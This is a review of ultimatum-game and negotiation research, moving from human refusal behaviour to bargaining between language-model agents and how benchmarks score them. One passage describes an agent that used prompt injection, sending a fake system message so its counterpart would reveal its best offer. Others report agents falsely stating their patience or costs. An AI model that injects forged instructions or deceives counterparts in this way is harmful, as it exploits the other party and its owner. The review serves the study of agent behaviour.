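| 50% | 44% | 4.44 | 2.75 | 72% |
| 80% | 77% | 4.20 | 3.92 | 81% |

The group that refused offers least often had the highest efficiency score, and its proposers earned almost three times as much as its responders. Responders earned the most in the group that refused 80% of lopsided offers. That group ranked third in efficiency, although its members divided their earnings most evenly.

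The responders who earned least refused about 40% of lopsided offers. If responders refuse 37.5% of 8:2 offers, a proposer earns 5 on average from making one, the same as from an equal offer. Near that rate, proposers have little reason to prefer either offer, so responders lose earnings by refusing often without getting many better offers. Six sessions are too few to establish this pattern, and the 80% figure comes from only 15 lopsided offers.

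Proposers made equal offers more often when refusals were hidden from them (49.8% of the time) than when they could see them (35.7%), which doesn't fit the idea that proposers are fair because they have seen refusals. The gap was already there in the first round, before anyone could have seen a refusal. Abbink and colleagues suggest that proposers who expect to see the response try 8:2 to find out what they can get away with, while those who won't see it choose the safe 5. On this account, the prospect of a refusal is enough to raise offers, and feedback lets proposers discover when they have been too cautious.

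### Changing partners and visible records

In *An experiment with ultimatum bargaining in a changing environment*, Winter and Zamir (2005) had participants play with one another and with computer programs. Some programs followed the equal division, while others behaved more like the textbook prediction. Participants behaved significantly differently depending on which programs were present. Winter and Zamir take this as support for an evolutionary explanation, in which behaviour adapts to the surrounding population.

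Abbink and colleagues found that proposers tended to move towards equal splits when they faced tough responders, and they cite an earlier version of this work for a similar tendency. This complicates testing people with a partner panel, because the choice of panel can change the behaviour that the tester is trying to measure, whereas it affects only the score of an agent that never changes.

Over a longer series of games, players can settle on equal sharing with very little waste. In *Learning (not) to yield*, Avrahami, Güth and colleagues (2013) had 128 students play 100 rounds each, randomly paired within groups of four proposers and four responders. In each round, the proposer chose an offer out of 10 while the responder named the smallest amount they would accept, and both then saw the two numbers. Offers averaged 4.97 and demands 4.79. The participants' earnings imply that they realised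 about 97% of the available surplus.

Participants didn't all share equally at first, but equal offers and demands became more common during the first half of the session. Whoever had more to lose from a failed deal had more reason to adjust. Suppose a proposer offers 3 and the responder demands 4, so the deal fails. The proposer could have kept 6 by offering 4, while the responder could have had 3 by demanding 3. Avrahami and colleagues call the feeling about such missed earnings regret, and found that it predicted how people, especially proposers, changed their behaviour. Telling people the median offer and demand in their group hardly sped up the move towards equality.

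This setting favoured refusal. Pairings were random, but each group had only four responders, so a proposer met each of them about 25 times. All the participants had already taken part in an ultimatum experiment, and 48 of them offered or demanded half throughout. Avrahami and colleagues observed in an earlier version of the paper that it was the responders who lowered their demands in the last few rounds, so at least some of them had apparently been holding out to improve later offers.

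Trying to look unyielding can backfire when the same two people play repeatedly. Slembeck (1999) paired each participant with a fixed partner and found a very high rate of conflict. Each side has a reason to look tough early on, and if both do, they keep losing deals.

In Abbink and colleagues' sessions, a responder could only contribute to a reputation shared by the whole group. Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *The Nature of Human Altruism*, describe a test with individual reputations. Responders met a new proposer in each round, and in one condition the proposer could see the responder's earlier decisions. Responders set higher minimum demands in that condition than when their record was hidden. They evidently understood that proposers would adapt, which is what makes a minimum demand profitable. But they also refused low offers when their record was hidden, so reputation doesn't account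 for all of their refusals.

### People against extortion programs

A player earns the most against a fixed extortion program by cooperating. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), people played against either extortion programs or generous ones.

The extortion programs finished ahead of every person they played, but they earned less on average than the generous programs. People lowered their own earnings by refusing to cooperate fully with the extortion programs. They lowered the programs' earnings even more, because an extortion program gains more from cooperation than its partner does.

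*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the opposite ranking. Its participants played for longer and knew that their partner was a computer, and they ended up cooperating with extortion programs about as often as with generous ones. Knowing that the partner is a machine may weaken the urge to punish it, and more rounds give people time to learn that resistance doesn't help. An extortion program's success therefore depends partly on how long it plays and what people believe about it.

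### Why people refuse

Deterrence can explain why responders refuse more when proposers are watching, but not why they still refuse almost a quarter of 8:2 offers when nobody will find out in time to react. Economists often explain these refusals by assuming that people dislike inequality. In the model from *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999), a person who gets less than their partner values the outcome at their own payoff minus α times the difference, where α measures how much the person dislikes being behind.

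A responder who accepts s out of 10 gets 10 − 2s less than the proposer, so accepting is worth s − α(10 − 2s). Refusing leaves both with 0 and is worth 0. The responder therefore refuses when s is less than 10α/(1 + 2α). This threshold is 2.5 if α is 0.5 and about 3.3 if α is 1, and it never exceeds 5. The model accounts for the main pattern in the ultimatum game using one number, α, for each person.

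But the model predicts the same refusals whether or not the proposer can see them, whereas Abbink and colleagues found a difference. It also predicts that nobody will refuse in the impunity game, where a refusal leaves the proposer's payoff unchanged and puts the responder further behind.

Yamagishi and colleagues tested that prediction in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009). They found that 30–40% of responders refused unfair offers in an impunity game, compared with 60–70% in the ultimatum game. The rate was similar in a private version, in which the proposer didn't know that the responder could refuse. These refusals couldn't punish anyone, reduce inequality or send a message. Yamagishi and colleagues attribute them to emotions such as anger, which commit people to acting consistently and preserving their integrity despite the immediate loss.

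Other evidence suggests that emotion contributes to refusals. Güth and Kocher describe an experiment in which a compulsory cooling-off period before the decision reduced refusals of unfair offers. When responders could choose whether to wait, they rarely did. Tight time limits increased refusals, although this effect disappeared as people repeated the game.

Concern for equality in general seems to play a smaller part. In a three-person version of the game, the proposer divides the sum among all three, but only one of the other two can refuse. Güth and Kocher report that neither the proposer nor the responder seemed to care much about the third person's share, although a later experiment with newspaper readers found some concern. Responders who readily refuse a low share for themselves often accept a division that gives the third person little.

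A later paper by Yamagishi and colleagues, *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity* (2012), found that people who refused unfair offers were no more generous, trustworthy or cooperative in other games than those who accepted. The researchers concluded from participants' answers to follow-up questions that people refuse unfair offers to avoid accepting an inferior status. A test of cooperativeness that gave credit for refusals alone would therefore reward many people who are not especially cooperative.

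A responder's motive for refusing makes little difference to a proposer who wants to earn as much as possible. An offer of 8:2 is a bad bet if responders refuse it more than 37.5% of the time, whether from anger, pride or calculation. A refusal can thus deter greedy offers even if the responder doesn't intend it to.

Anger may even work better than calculation, because it makes the threat to refuse a single low offer credible. An angry responder wants to refuse after seeing the offer, so they don't need to commit in advance, as long as the proposer expects the anger and the responder doesn't have time to calm down.

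### How refusals can persist

Gale and colleagues built a model to show why people might not learn to accept low offers, even though refusing costs them money. In the model, the proposer makes either a high offer, which gives each side 2, or a low offer, which gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts. If the responder refuses the low offer, both get 0.

There is a large population of proposers and another of responders. Let x be the fraction of proposers who make high offers and y the fraction of responders who would accept a low one. A strategy spreads when it earns more than the alternative, so the two fractions change at these rates:

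- x changes at the rate x(1 − x)(2 − 3y).
- y changes at the rate y(1 − y)(1 − x).

The term 2 − 3y is the average difference between what a high offer earns and what a low offer earns. High offers spread as long as fewer than two thirds of responders would accept a low one. The term 1 − x is the fraction of offers that are low. Responders learn to accept low offers only by losing money when they refuse them, so the pressure to become pliable almost disappears once nearly all offers are high. If 1% of offers are low, a responder who would refuse them loses an average of 0.01 per game.

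As long as anyone still makes low offers, responders are under some pressure to accept them, and given enough time this could remove the refusals. Gale and colleagues therefore added mistakes. In each population, a small fraction of people learn the wrong lesson, perhaps because they confuse this game with another one, and are equally likely to adopt either strategy. Mistaken proposers make some low offers, which teaches responders to accept. Mistakes among responders counteract this by moving their population towards an even mix of accepting and refusing. At that mix, a low offer earns 1.5 on average, so high offers remain the better choice.

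Refusals of low offers persist if responders' error rate is more than about 5.8 times the proposers' rate. Between 41% and 50% of responders are then ready to refuse a low offer, although they rarely receive one. Gale and colleagues argue that responders will make more mistakes than proposers because people pay less attention when less is at stake. When low offers are rare, how a responder treats them hardly affects the responder's earnings.

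The outcome also depends on how much the proposer gains when a low offer is accepted. If the gain were 5 instead of 3 and half of responders accepted, a low offer would earn 2.5 on average, more than the 2 from a high offer. Proposers would switch to low offers, and responders would learn to accept them. Refusals could then persist only if mistaken responders leaned strongly towards refusing.

Gale and colleagues also simulated a game with a sum of 40 and every whole-number offer from 1 to 40. When each side's error rate depended on how much it had at stake, offers settled at 9, or 22.5% of the sum. They stress that this figure depends on their assumptions. People offer much more in experiments, which Gale and colleagues attribute to habits from everyday bargaining. Refusing an everyday offer can protect a reputation or leave time to find a better deal, so customs formed in that setting should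 give responders more than a pure ultimatum game would.

On this view, anger and deterrence can both explain why people refuse low offers. People refuse because a low offer makes them angry, and the tendency to get angry survives because it usually benefits them or does them very little harm. Gale and colleagues compare this behaviour to leaving a tip in a restaurant one will never visit again. Most people follow the custom without calculating, and would feel uncomfortable breaking it.

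People seem to be slow to learn the textbook strategy, even without a human partner. In *Ultimatum Game Behavior in a Social-Preferences Vacuum Chamber*, participants knew they were playing against computers, which copied the behaviour of people in an earlier round of the experiment. The participants still ended up far from the selfish prediction, probably because they were unsure what their partner would do and hadn't finished learning.

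But slow learning can't be the whole explanation. Abbink and colleagues describe an experiment from 1996 in which a refusal reduced the proposer's payoff in one condition and increased it in another. Only the responder knew which condition applied. The responder's payoffs were the same in both, so a learner that tracked only its own earnings would have refused equally often. People refused significantly more often when refusing reduced the proposer's payoff.

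## Bargaining between language-model agents

People often refuse low offers even when refusing costs them money and can't improve later offers. Language models learn from human-written text, but developers then train them to be helpful, which could make them more pliable than people. An unequal deal between two models can mean that one demanded nearly everything, that the other gave in too easily, or simply that one negotiated better. The total surplus they realise doesn't show which of these happened.

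### Refusing low offers

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises earlier tests of language models as responders in the ultimatum game. The models tended to reject low offers unless the prompt told them to act as purely rational maximisers, so a single instruction can make a resistant agent pliable. How closely their behaviour resembled people's depended on the model and the prompt.

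*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tried to induce sadness or disgust in models, then offered them less than half of various sums in the ultimatum game. Most models refused more often than in a neutral state, as people do. But the game is so widely studied that the models may have been reproducing results from their training data. If so, the effect might not carry over to negotiations that look different.

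*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in a less familiar game. The first player proposes a division of 100 points. If the second player refuses, it makes a counteroffer. If the first player refuses that, it makes a final offer. Each delay multiplies the first player's points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4.

The textbook prediction again comes from working backwards. In the last stage, the first player could demand all 100 points, which would be worth 36 to it after two delays. In the second stage, the second player therefore has to offer 60, which is also worth 36 to the first player. The second player keeps the other 40, which are worth 16 to it. A second player that cares only about points should therefore accept any opening offer above 16.

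GPT-5.4 often refused much more than that. Fu and colleagues collected 100 responses to each possible opening offer. After refusing, the model usually offered 60 back, which would give the first player 36. The last column shows the first player's average earnings from each opening offer, calculated using that figure.

| Opening offer to GPT-5.4 | Accepted | First player's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
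| 24 | 30% | 48.0 |
| 30 | 62% | 57.1 |
| 34 | 84% | 61.2 |
| 38 | 98% | 61.5 |

A first player that knew these rates would offer something in the 30s instead of 16. Of these four offers, 38 earns the first player the most and leaves the model with an average of 37.6. The model's exploitability is therefore about 12 points if the fair reference point is an equal split, but only about 2 if it is 40, the amount GPT-5.4 usually offered when it moved first.

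GPT-5.4's counteroffer of 60 was the textbook one, but the model rejected offers worth 24 or 30 points to make a counteroffer worth 16 to itself. In a typical explanation of its own opening offers, it calculated that the second player should accept 17 or more, so it refused offers that, by its own calculation, a partner should accept. In this game GPT-5.4 was a resisting agent, though it settled for less than half.

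Fu and colleagues also had 78 people play ten rounds each, some with one another and some with GPT-5.4. Human first players offered the model less than they offered people (38.2 points on average, compared with 41.7) and kept more of the realised payoff (62.4%, compared with 57.5%). In the main human–model condition, 5 of the 260 games ended without a deal, compared with 11 of the 130 games between people.

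First players lowered their offers to the model by about one point per round. Offers to people fell at a similar rate, so the decline doesn't show that first players learned to exploit the model. The model had no memory of earlier rounds, so it couldn't refuse offers in order to build a reputation.

People accepted 97.6% of the model's offers below 50 when its earnings could determine another participant's payment, compared with 86.0% when its earnings went to nobody. Commercial agents usually bargain for someone, so their partners may be more willing to accept unequal offers than people in a laboratory who bargain with a machine that represents nobody.

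Users may also be comfortable with agents that refuse offers on their behalf. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) found that people considered a refusal in the ultimatum game no less appropriate from a model acting for a person than from a person.

### Similar efficiency, different shares

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over supply contracts. A contract specifies a quantity, q, and a total payment, T. The seller makes each unit for $30 and the buyer resells it for $60. The buyer knows whether demand is high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40, but the seller doesn't. The two sides alternate offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing without a deal. Their profits are:

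- Buyer: 60 × expected sales − T
- Seller: T − 30q

The payment cancels out when the two profits are added, so the total depends only on the quantity. When demand is high, the best quantity is 80, which gives expected sales of about 76 units and a total profit of about $2,160. Any payment between $2,400 and about $4,560 leaves both sides better off than no deal. Efficiency measures whether the agents chose a good quantity, not how the payment divides the surplus between them.

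In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each played copies of themselves. They agreed 98.9% of the time and realised 95.4% of the surplus before discounting for delay. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and realised 66.2% of the surplus after discounting.

The providers' top models had similar efficiency scores before discounting, but they divided the surplus very differently.

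| Model playing itself | Surplus realised | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro (Google) | 99.8% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 98.7% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 98.2% | 37.9% |

Averaged over each provider's three models, the buyer's share was 40% for OpenAI, 50% for Google and 70% for Alibaba. Each model bargained with a copy of itself, so these differences don't mean that any model is better than its partner. Qwen3-Max took 91.4% as a buyer and gave up 91.4% as a seller, which is as much evidence that it yields when selling as that it is demanding when buying. Averaging over both roles would hide this imbalance.

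Weaker models sometimes accepted deals that were worse than no deal. In the lowest of the three tiers, 19.2% of negotiations ended with a contract that lost money for one side, although both agents were prompted to refuse such contracts. The rate was 0.6% in the middle tier and zero in the top tier. Most of the losses occurred when buyers agreed to pay more than they could expect to earn.

Agents that accepted a loss failed at calculating, following instructions or both, since even a yielding agent insists on gaining something. This failure may not affect the efficiency score at all. A high-demand buyer that pays $4,700 for 80 units loses about $140, but the two sides' combined profit is still about $2,160 and the score is 100%. GPT-4o-mini realised 84.6% of the surplus even though 36.2% of its negotiations produced a loss for one side. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but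 Risky Game*, also found overspending and unreasonable deals in simulated consumer purchases, along with large differences in how well models bargained for their users.

### Pairing different models

Liang and Xu also paired the three top models with one another, in both roles, and all 1,440 negotiations ended in a deal. They then paired GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini, and those negotiations all ended in a deal too. The table shows the first model's share of the surplus in each role, with averages calculated from the published results.

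| Pairing | First model buys | First model sells | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.2 | 54% | 57% | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max | 79% | 39% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max | 66% | 41% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini | 52% | 65% | 59% |

The stronger bargainer got between 54% and 59% of the surplus, averaged over both roles. Most of these results seem to reflect unequal skill. For example, GPT-5.2 held out longer as a seller than GPT-5-mini and got better terms without losing any deals.

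The case closest to surplus capture is Gemini-3-Pro buying from Qwen3-Max, where the seller kept only 21% of the surplus. Gemini's opening offers claimed 82–92% of it. When selling, Qwen tended to add a margin to its costs instead of challenging the buyer's demand. The experiment doesn't show whether Gemini would have offered more to a seller that refused.

Self-play had not revealed Gemini-3-Pro's advantage. It divided the surplus almost equally with itself but came out ahead of both other models.

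Models from the same provider often bargain alike, so a partner panel drawn from one provider may be narrow even if it includes many models. In other games, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) similarly found that the provider explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than a model's size, reasoning ability or generation did. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

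### Patience as a line in the prompt

An unequal division isn't always a sign of exploitation, because bargaining theory predicts that a patient party gets more. Liang and Xu gave each agent a *discount factor*, the fraction of a profit's value that remains after one round of delay, and told both agents both numbers. Suppose the buyer's factor is 0.4 and the seller's is 0.9. Let b be the buyer's share when it proposes and s the seller's share when it proposes. With no private information or round limit, each side offers the other exactly what waiting would be worth:

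- b = 1 − 0.9s
- s = 1 − 0.4b

The solution is b ≈ 0.16 and s ≈ 0.94, so the impatient buyer gets about 16% of the surplus when it proposes and 6% when the seller proposes. In Liang and Xu's benchmark, which allows for private information, the buyer gets about 13%.

The models moved in the predicted direction but stayed closer to an equal split. In self-play, impatient buyers got 40.2%. When the two sides' patience was reversed, buyers got 70.9%, compared with a benchmark of about 91%. In *LLM Rationalis?*, by contrast, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues found that models made extreme opening offers and did not adapt to differences in bargaining power the way people did. The results may differ partly because Liang and Xu's prompts stated each side's patience, so the agents did not have to infer who was in the stronger position.

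Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share to patience. But the factors in that calculation explained only about 15% of the total variation and did not include the provider. Pairings of different top models allow a more direct comparison. In these, changing the patience settings moved the buyer's share by about 35 percentage points, while swapping which model bought and which sold moved it by 7 to 18 points.

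A company can choose the discount factor it puts in its agent's prompt, and that factor doesn't have to match what delay really costs the company. Suppose a seller's true factor is 0.7 and the buyer's stated factor is 0.9. For seven of the nine models, the seller earned the most on average by claiming 0.9. The buyer had no way to check the claim. The seller is like a responder that announces a minimum it can't prove it will stick to, except that here the buyer believes the claim.

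Claiming more patience did not always help. When the true discount factor was 0.9, five of the nine models did better as buyers with a lower one. Liang and Xu changed only one side's prompt at a time and measured the gains on the same negotiations they used to find the best setting. Their results show that a false claim can shift the division, but not how much an agent would gain from it once the other side expected such claims.

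### Generous offers and easy agreement

Agents can also give away surplus through their own offers. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with two older language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with *Bayesian agents*, programs that estimate how much the other players value things and update the estimates after each response.

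Groups of three traded coloured chips. Each player started with 10 chips of each colour, in games with two, three or four colours. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player had private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. Players took turns proposing swaps and made nine proposals in all. If both of the other players accepted, the software chose one at random to make the trade. People received the increase in the value of their chips as a bonus.

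In the three-colour game, GPT-4o realised 62% of the largest possible total gain and people realised 59%, but they traded differently. People usually asked for about as many chips as they gave, and other people often refused. The language models proposed trades that brought them little gain or a loss, sometimes giving up to five chips for one, and other copies of the model usually accepted.

Giving five chips for one isn't necessarily generous, since the five may be worth little to the player giving them away. But five green chips are worth $2.50, and the chip received in return is worth at most $1.00, so the proposer loses at least $1.50. A partner who values the chip they give up at $0.20 gains $2.30.

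The Bayesian agents realised 74–80% of the possible gain across the three versions of the game, the most of any agents, so an efficiency score would rank them first. They proposed whatever trade had the largest expected gain for themselves and accepted any trade that made them better off. Each was therefore extractive when proposing and pliable when responding. Their proposals often failed, but a refusal used up only one turn, and the players learned something about one another's values from it. Every trade they made benefited both sides, while some of the language models' trades did not.

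Qian and colleagues put people, language models and Bayesian agents in separate groups. Within a group, a model that gives away too much on its own turn can receive equally generous offers on the others' turns. The results are evidence that the two language models yield, but they don't show how much a Bayesian agent or a person would have taken from them. Qian and colleagues warn that more extractive partners could exploit this generosity.

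In *Talking terms*, Kirshner, Pan and Wu compared language-model agents with people from an earlier study of supply-chain negotiations. The agents relied on simple rules and mostly behaved like human negotiators, but they were more inclined to agree. This raised efficiency and may also have raised inequality. That would fit with agents accepting unequal deals that people would reject, but the higher agreement rate alone could also come from fewer misunderstandings or less stubbornness over small differences.

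Kirshner and colleagues also tested what happens when agents believe their costs are higher than they are. This deception could improve the supplier's results, but it made the retailer's results worse and reduced efficiency. The earlier rice trade shows why. A seller whose true limit is $1.00 but who believes it is $1.40 will refuse $1.10 and may get a better price from a buyer who would pay up to $2.00. But the seller will lose every deal with buyers whose limits are between $1.00 and $1.40. The false belief works like a commitment to refuse low offers, with the same benefits and drawbacks.

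### Stronger and weaker models trading real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal agents with goods that people owned. Anthropic, which develops Claude, recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Agents based on Claude then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting the people they represented.

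Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning that participants exchanged the goods afterwards. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

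Because the models were assigned at random, these differences are good evidence that the choice of model affected the outcome. In the mixed markets, participants represented by Opus completed about two more deals than those represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Together, these effects imply that an item would sell for about $5 more if Opus sold it to Haiku than if Haiku sold it to Opus. The average price was about $20. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

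Anthropic notes that the price effects may be overestimated if Opus was better at finding promising deals, because only items that sold have prices. The price effects also don't measure how the surplus was split, since an extra $2.68 could be a small part of the total gain on one item and most of it on another. The experiment shows that the models differed in skill and that Haiku, the weaker one, conceded more on price. It doesn't show that Haiku would have accepted almost any offer, or that Opus tested whether it would.

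Participants barely noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), deals made by Opus scored 4.05 and deals made by Haiku scored 4.06. Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. Asking users whether a deal was fair is therefore a poor way to detect that their agent is conceding too much.

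Some participants had told their agents to bargain aggressively. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set much higher asking prices, and no significant effect remained after Anthropic adjusted for this. They weren't significantly more likely to make a sale, and aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less.

Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more (p = 0.778), which is weak evidence that instructions don't matter. The implied 95% confidence interval runs from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more, so aggressive instructions could have saved buyers as much as having Opus did. Participants also chose their own instructions, whereas Anthropic assigned the models at random.

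### Warmth and dominance

Instructions appeared to matter more when people wrote them to win a competition. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) had 253 participants write prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and negotiated with every other agent, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. One scenario was a simple sale, and two others involved several issues on which the parties could trade concessions.

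Another model, GPT-4.5, rated how much each prompt emphasised warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and self-interest). Warm agents reached more deals. In negotiations with several issues, this earned them more points overall and created more total value. But they got fewer points per deal than colder agents did. Dominant agents got more points per deal but created less value with their partners.

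Warm agents would score higher on efficiency because they reach more agreements, but the score wouldn't reflect the worse terms they accepted. Warmth isn't the same as yielding, though. In negotiations over several issues, warm agents still came out ahead overall, because a deal on worse terms earns more than no deal. These findings are also correlations, and participants who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways.

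A later version of the study covered more than 180,000 negotiations. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent from that version, "The Art of the Deal", whose prompt called for ruthless tactics and dismissed fairness. Other language-model agents often resisted its greed by walking away, so it also struggled to claim value for itself.

The prompt for "Therapist 2.0" put building rapport first, but also told the agent to use what it learned to get "every drop of value you can out of this deal". The agent was good at reaching deals, creating value and claiming value, and its partners rated it well. This suggests that agents may refuse an openly ruthless partner but accept demands from a friendly one. As in Project Deal, the other side's satisfaction doesn't show who got the surplus.

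### Partners that learn what an agent will accept

One agent in the same competition, "Inject+Voss", learned its partners' limits by *prompt injection*, hiding instructions in a message so that another model follows them. It sent its partner a fake system message that asked for three offers, from the partner's opening offer to its best and final one, and promised that Inject+Voss wouldn't see the answer. Whenever the partner later proposed anything worse than the best offer it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked how it was supposed to do that.

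This agent claimed more value than any other in the version of the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, and it ranked in the bottom 4% for how its partners rated the negotiation. A security flaw made this surplus capture possible. Once a partner had revealed its limit, it couldn't effectively hold out for a good price, even if it had intended to.

An agent can also learn a partner's weaknesses through practice. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer against a seller that never changed. Both started as the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. They negotiated the prices of 802 products without access to each other's limits. Software prevented the seller from agreeing to a price below its cost.

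The buyer's reward for a mutually beneficial deal was its share of the surplus. It earned the maximum reward of 1 if it pushed the price down to the seller's cost, and 0 if the two failed to agree.

Liu and colleagues found that untrained models often gave in within a few turns, revealed their limits or overspent to close a deal. Before training, the buyer opened with offers close to its budget. Over the first 12 rounds of training, it learned to open much lower and got better prices. By round 20, its offers were so low that many negotiations ended in deadlock. It then learned to make concessions and argue more persuasively, and its share of the surplus rose again.

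The trained buyer extracted more surplus than models over ten times its size. It also did well against stronger sellers it had not faced in training and against sellers with hostile instructions, so it had learned something more general than one partner's habits.

This is the clearest case of learned surplus capture among these experiments, because the reward depended on the buyer's share and the seller could not adapt. The seller wasn't completely pliable. Its refusals caused the deadlock and made greed unprofitable for a while, but the buyer learned to get around them without returning to its original generous offers. An efficiency score would fall during the deadlock and recover as deals resumed, even though the seller was now getting less from each deal. Liu and colleagues did not train the seller in response, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its share a seller could win back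 by learning too.

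## Benchmarks and better measures

Some benchmarks rank agents by their own share of the surplus, which Liu, Chen and colleagues used to reward their buyer. An agent can do well on these by extracting surplus from its partner. Other benchmarks rank agents by the two sides' combined gain, and an agent can do well on those by yielding to its partner.

### Efficient deals and balanced deals

*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgenticPay, a benchmark of 160 negotiations over goods, food deliveries, taxi rides and apartments. A deal sets a price and several other terms, such as the length of a lease. The price only moves surplus from one side to the other, but the other terms can create surplus. For example, a long lease may benefit the landlord more than it inconveniences the tenant.

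Let r_b and r_s be the buyer's and seller's gains, each divided by the largest total gain available. Their sum is the efficiency of the deal, and deals with a sum of 1 form the frontier. AgenticPay's frontier region includes every deal within 0.05 of the frontier. Its fair-and-efficient region also requires r_b × r_s to be at least 0.20. On the frontier, this means each side needs at least about 28% of the surplus, so a 7:3 split passes (product 0.21) and an 8:2 split fails (product 0.16).

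Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the efficient frontier in 21.2% of its deals and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%. But only 8.5% of Claude's deals and 8.1% of GPT-5.4's were both fair and efficient. With at most 160 deals per model, that 0.4-point gap is less than one deal. About 60% of Claude's frontier deals were too lopsided to count as fair, compared with about 44% of GPT-5.4's. Each model played both buyer and seller, so these figures don't show how much either would take from a weaker partner.

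Claude's deals were no less balanced overall. The table gives averages over all 160 tasks, with failed negotiations counted as 0 in the first three columns.

| Model | Efficiency (max. 1) | Nash product (max. 0.25) | Smaller gain (max. 0.5) | GlobalScore (max. 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 0.075 | 0.148 | 42.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.43 | 0.064 | 0.126 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.060 | 0.119 | 35.6 |

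Accounting for how the surplus is divided doesn't change this order. Claude falls behind GPT-5.4 only on GlobalScore, the benchmark's main measure, because 7.5% of Claude's negotiations ran out of time, compared with 3.1% of GPT-5.4's.

GlobalScore already rewards balance. A deal in round t scores 0.99^(t−1) × (20 + 320 × r_b × r_s), and a negotiation without a deal scores −2.6. An immediate 5:5 split would score 100 and an immediate 9:1 split 48.8, so this score detects extraction where an efficiency score would not. But it still favours yielding over resisting. Against the panel of half extracting and half yielding partners, the yielding agent would average 87.2, the resisting agent 74.3 and the extracting agent 61.6.

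Other welfare functions have the same bias. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) re-examines a benchmark that added up the players' gains, and also reports the Nash product and the smallest gain. Both must score a 9:1 split higher than no deal, because the split is a Pareto improvement.

### Counting only the agent's own share

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TERMS-Bench, a benchmark in which 13 language models each bargain over a price in 1,800 negotiations with a simulated buyer or seller. In a third of these, no price suits both sides and the agent should walk away.

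The main measure, "surplus efficiency", is the tested agent's gain divided by the total surplus, averaged over the negotiations in which a deal is possible. A failed deal counts as 0. Despite its name, the measure is a surplus share rather than an efficiency score, because it leaves out the simulated partner's gain, which is the rest of the surplus in each deal.

Twelve of the 13 models closed over 93% of the possible deals. Since the parties bargain only over a price, the deal rate is also the efficiency score, and it barely differs among these twelve. The shares of the surplus they captured differ much more.

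| Model | Possible deals closed | Agent's share per deal | Partner's share per deal | Rank by surplus efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 70% | 30% | 1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72% | 28% | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 54% | 47% | 11 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 48% | 12 |

Doubao closed the most deals and came closest to an equal split on average, yet it ranks second from last. Ranking models by how close their average split is to equal would put Doubao first and GPT-5.4 second, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 in the last two places. That ranking would also have a weakness, because an average near 50% can result from very lopsided deals in both directions.

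Zhang and colleagues also calculate a reference policy that earns as much as possible from the simulated partner. Claude Opus 4.6 earned 76.3% as much as this policy, which implies that the policy takes about 91% of the surplus. The best possible agent on this measure would therefore take roughly as large a share as the extracting agent. It could take this much because the partner's acceptance rule has no fairness requirement. The partner never accepts a loss, but it becomes more willing to accept other offers as the deadline approaches.

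*E-Commerce Bench* sets an even more one-sided standard. Its ideal buyer closes every deal with an honest supplier at the lowest price the supplier would accept, which leaves the supplier no gain. The benchmark ranks agents by their share of the surplus in completed deals, so a buyer's rank doesn't directly fall when its demands cause a negotiation to fail.

These measures are reasonable for judging how well an agent bargains for its owner, but they don't measure cooperativeness, because an agent scores higher when it gains at its partner's expense.

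### Repairing the outcome score

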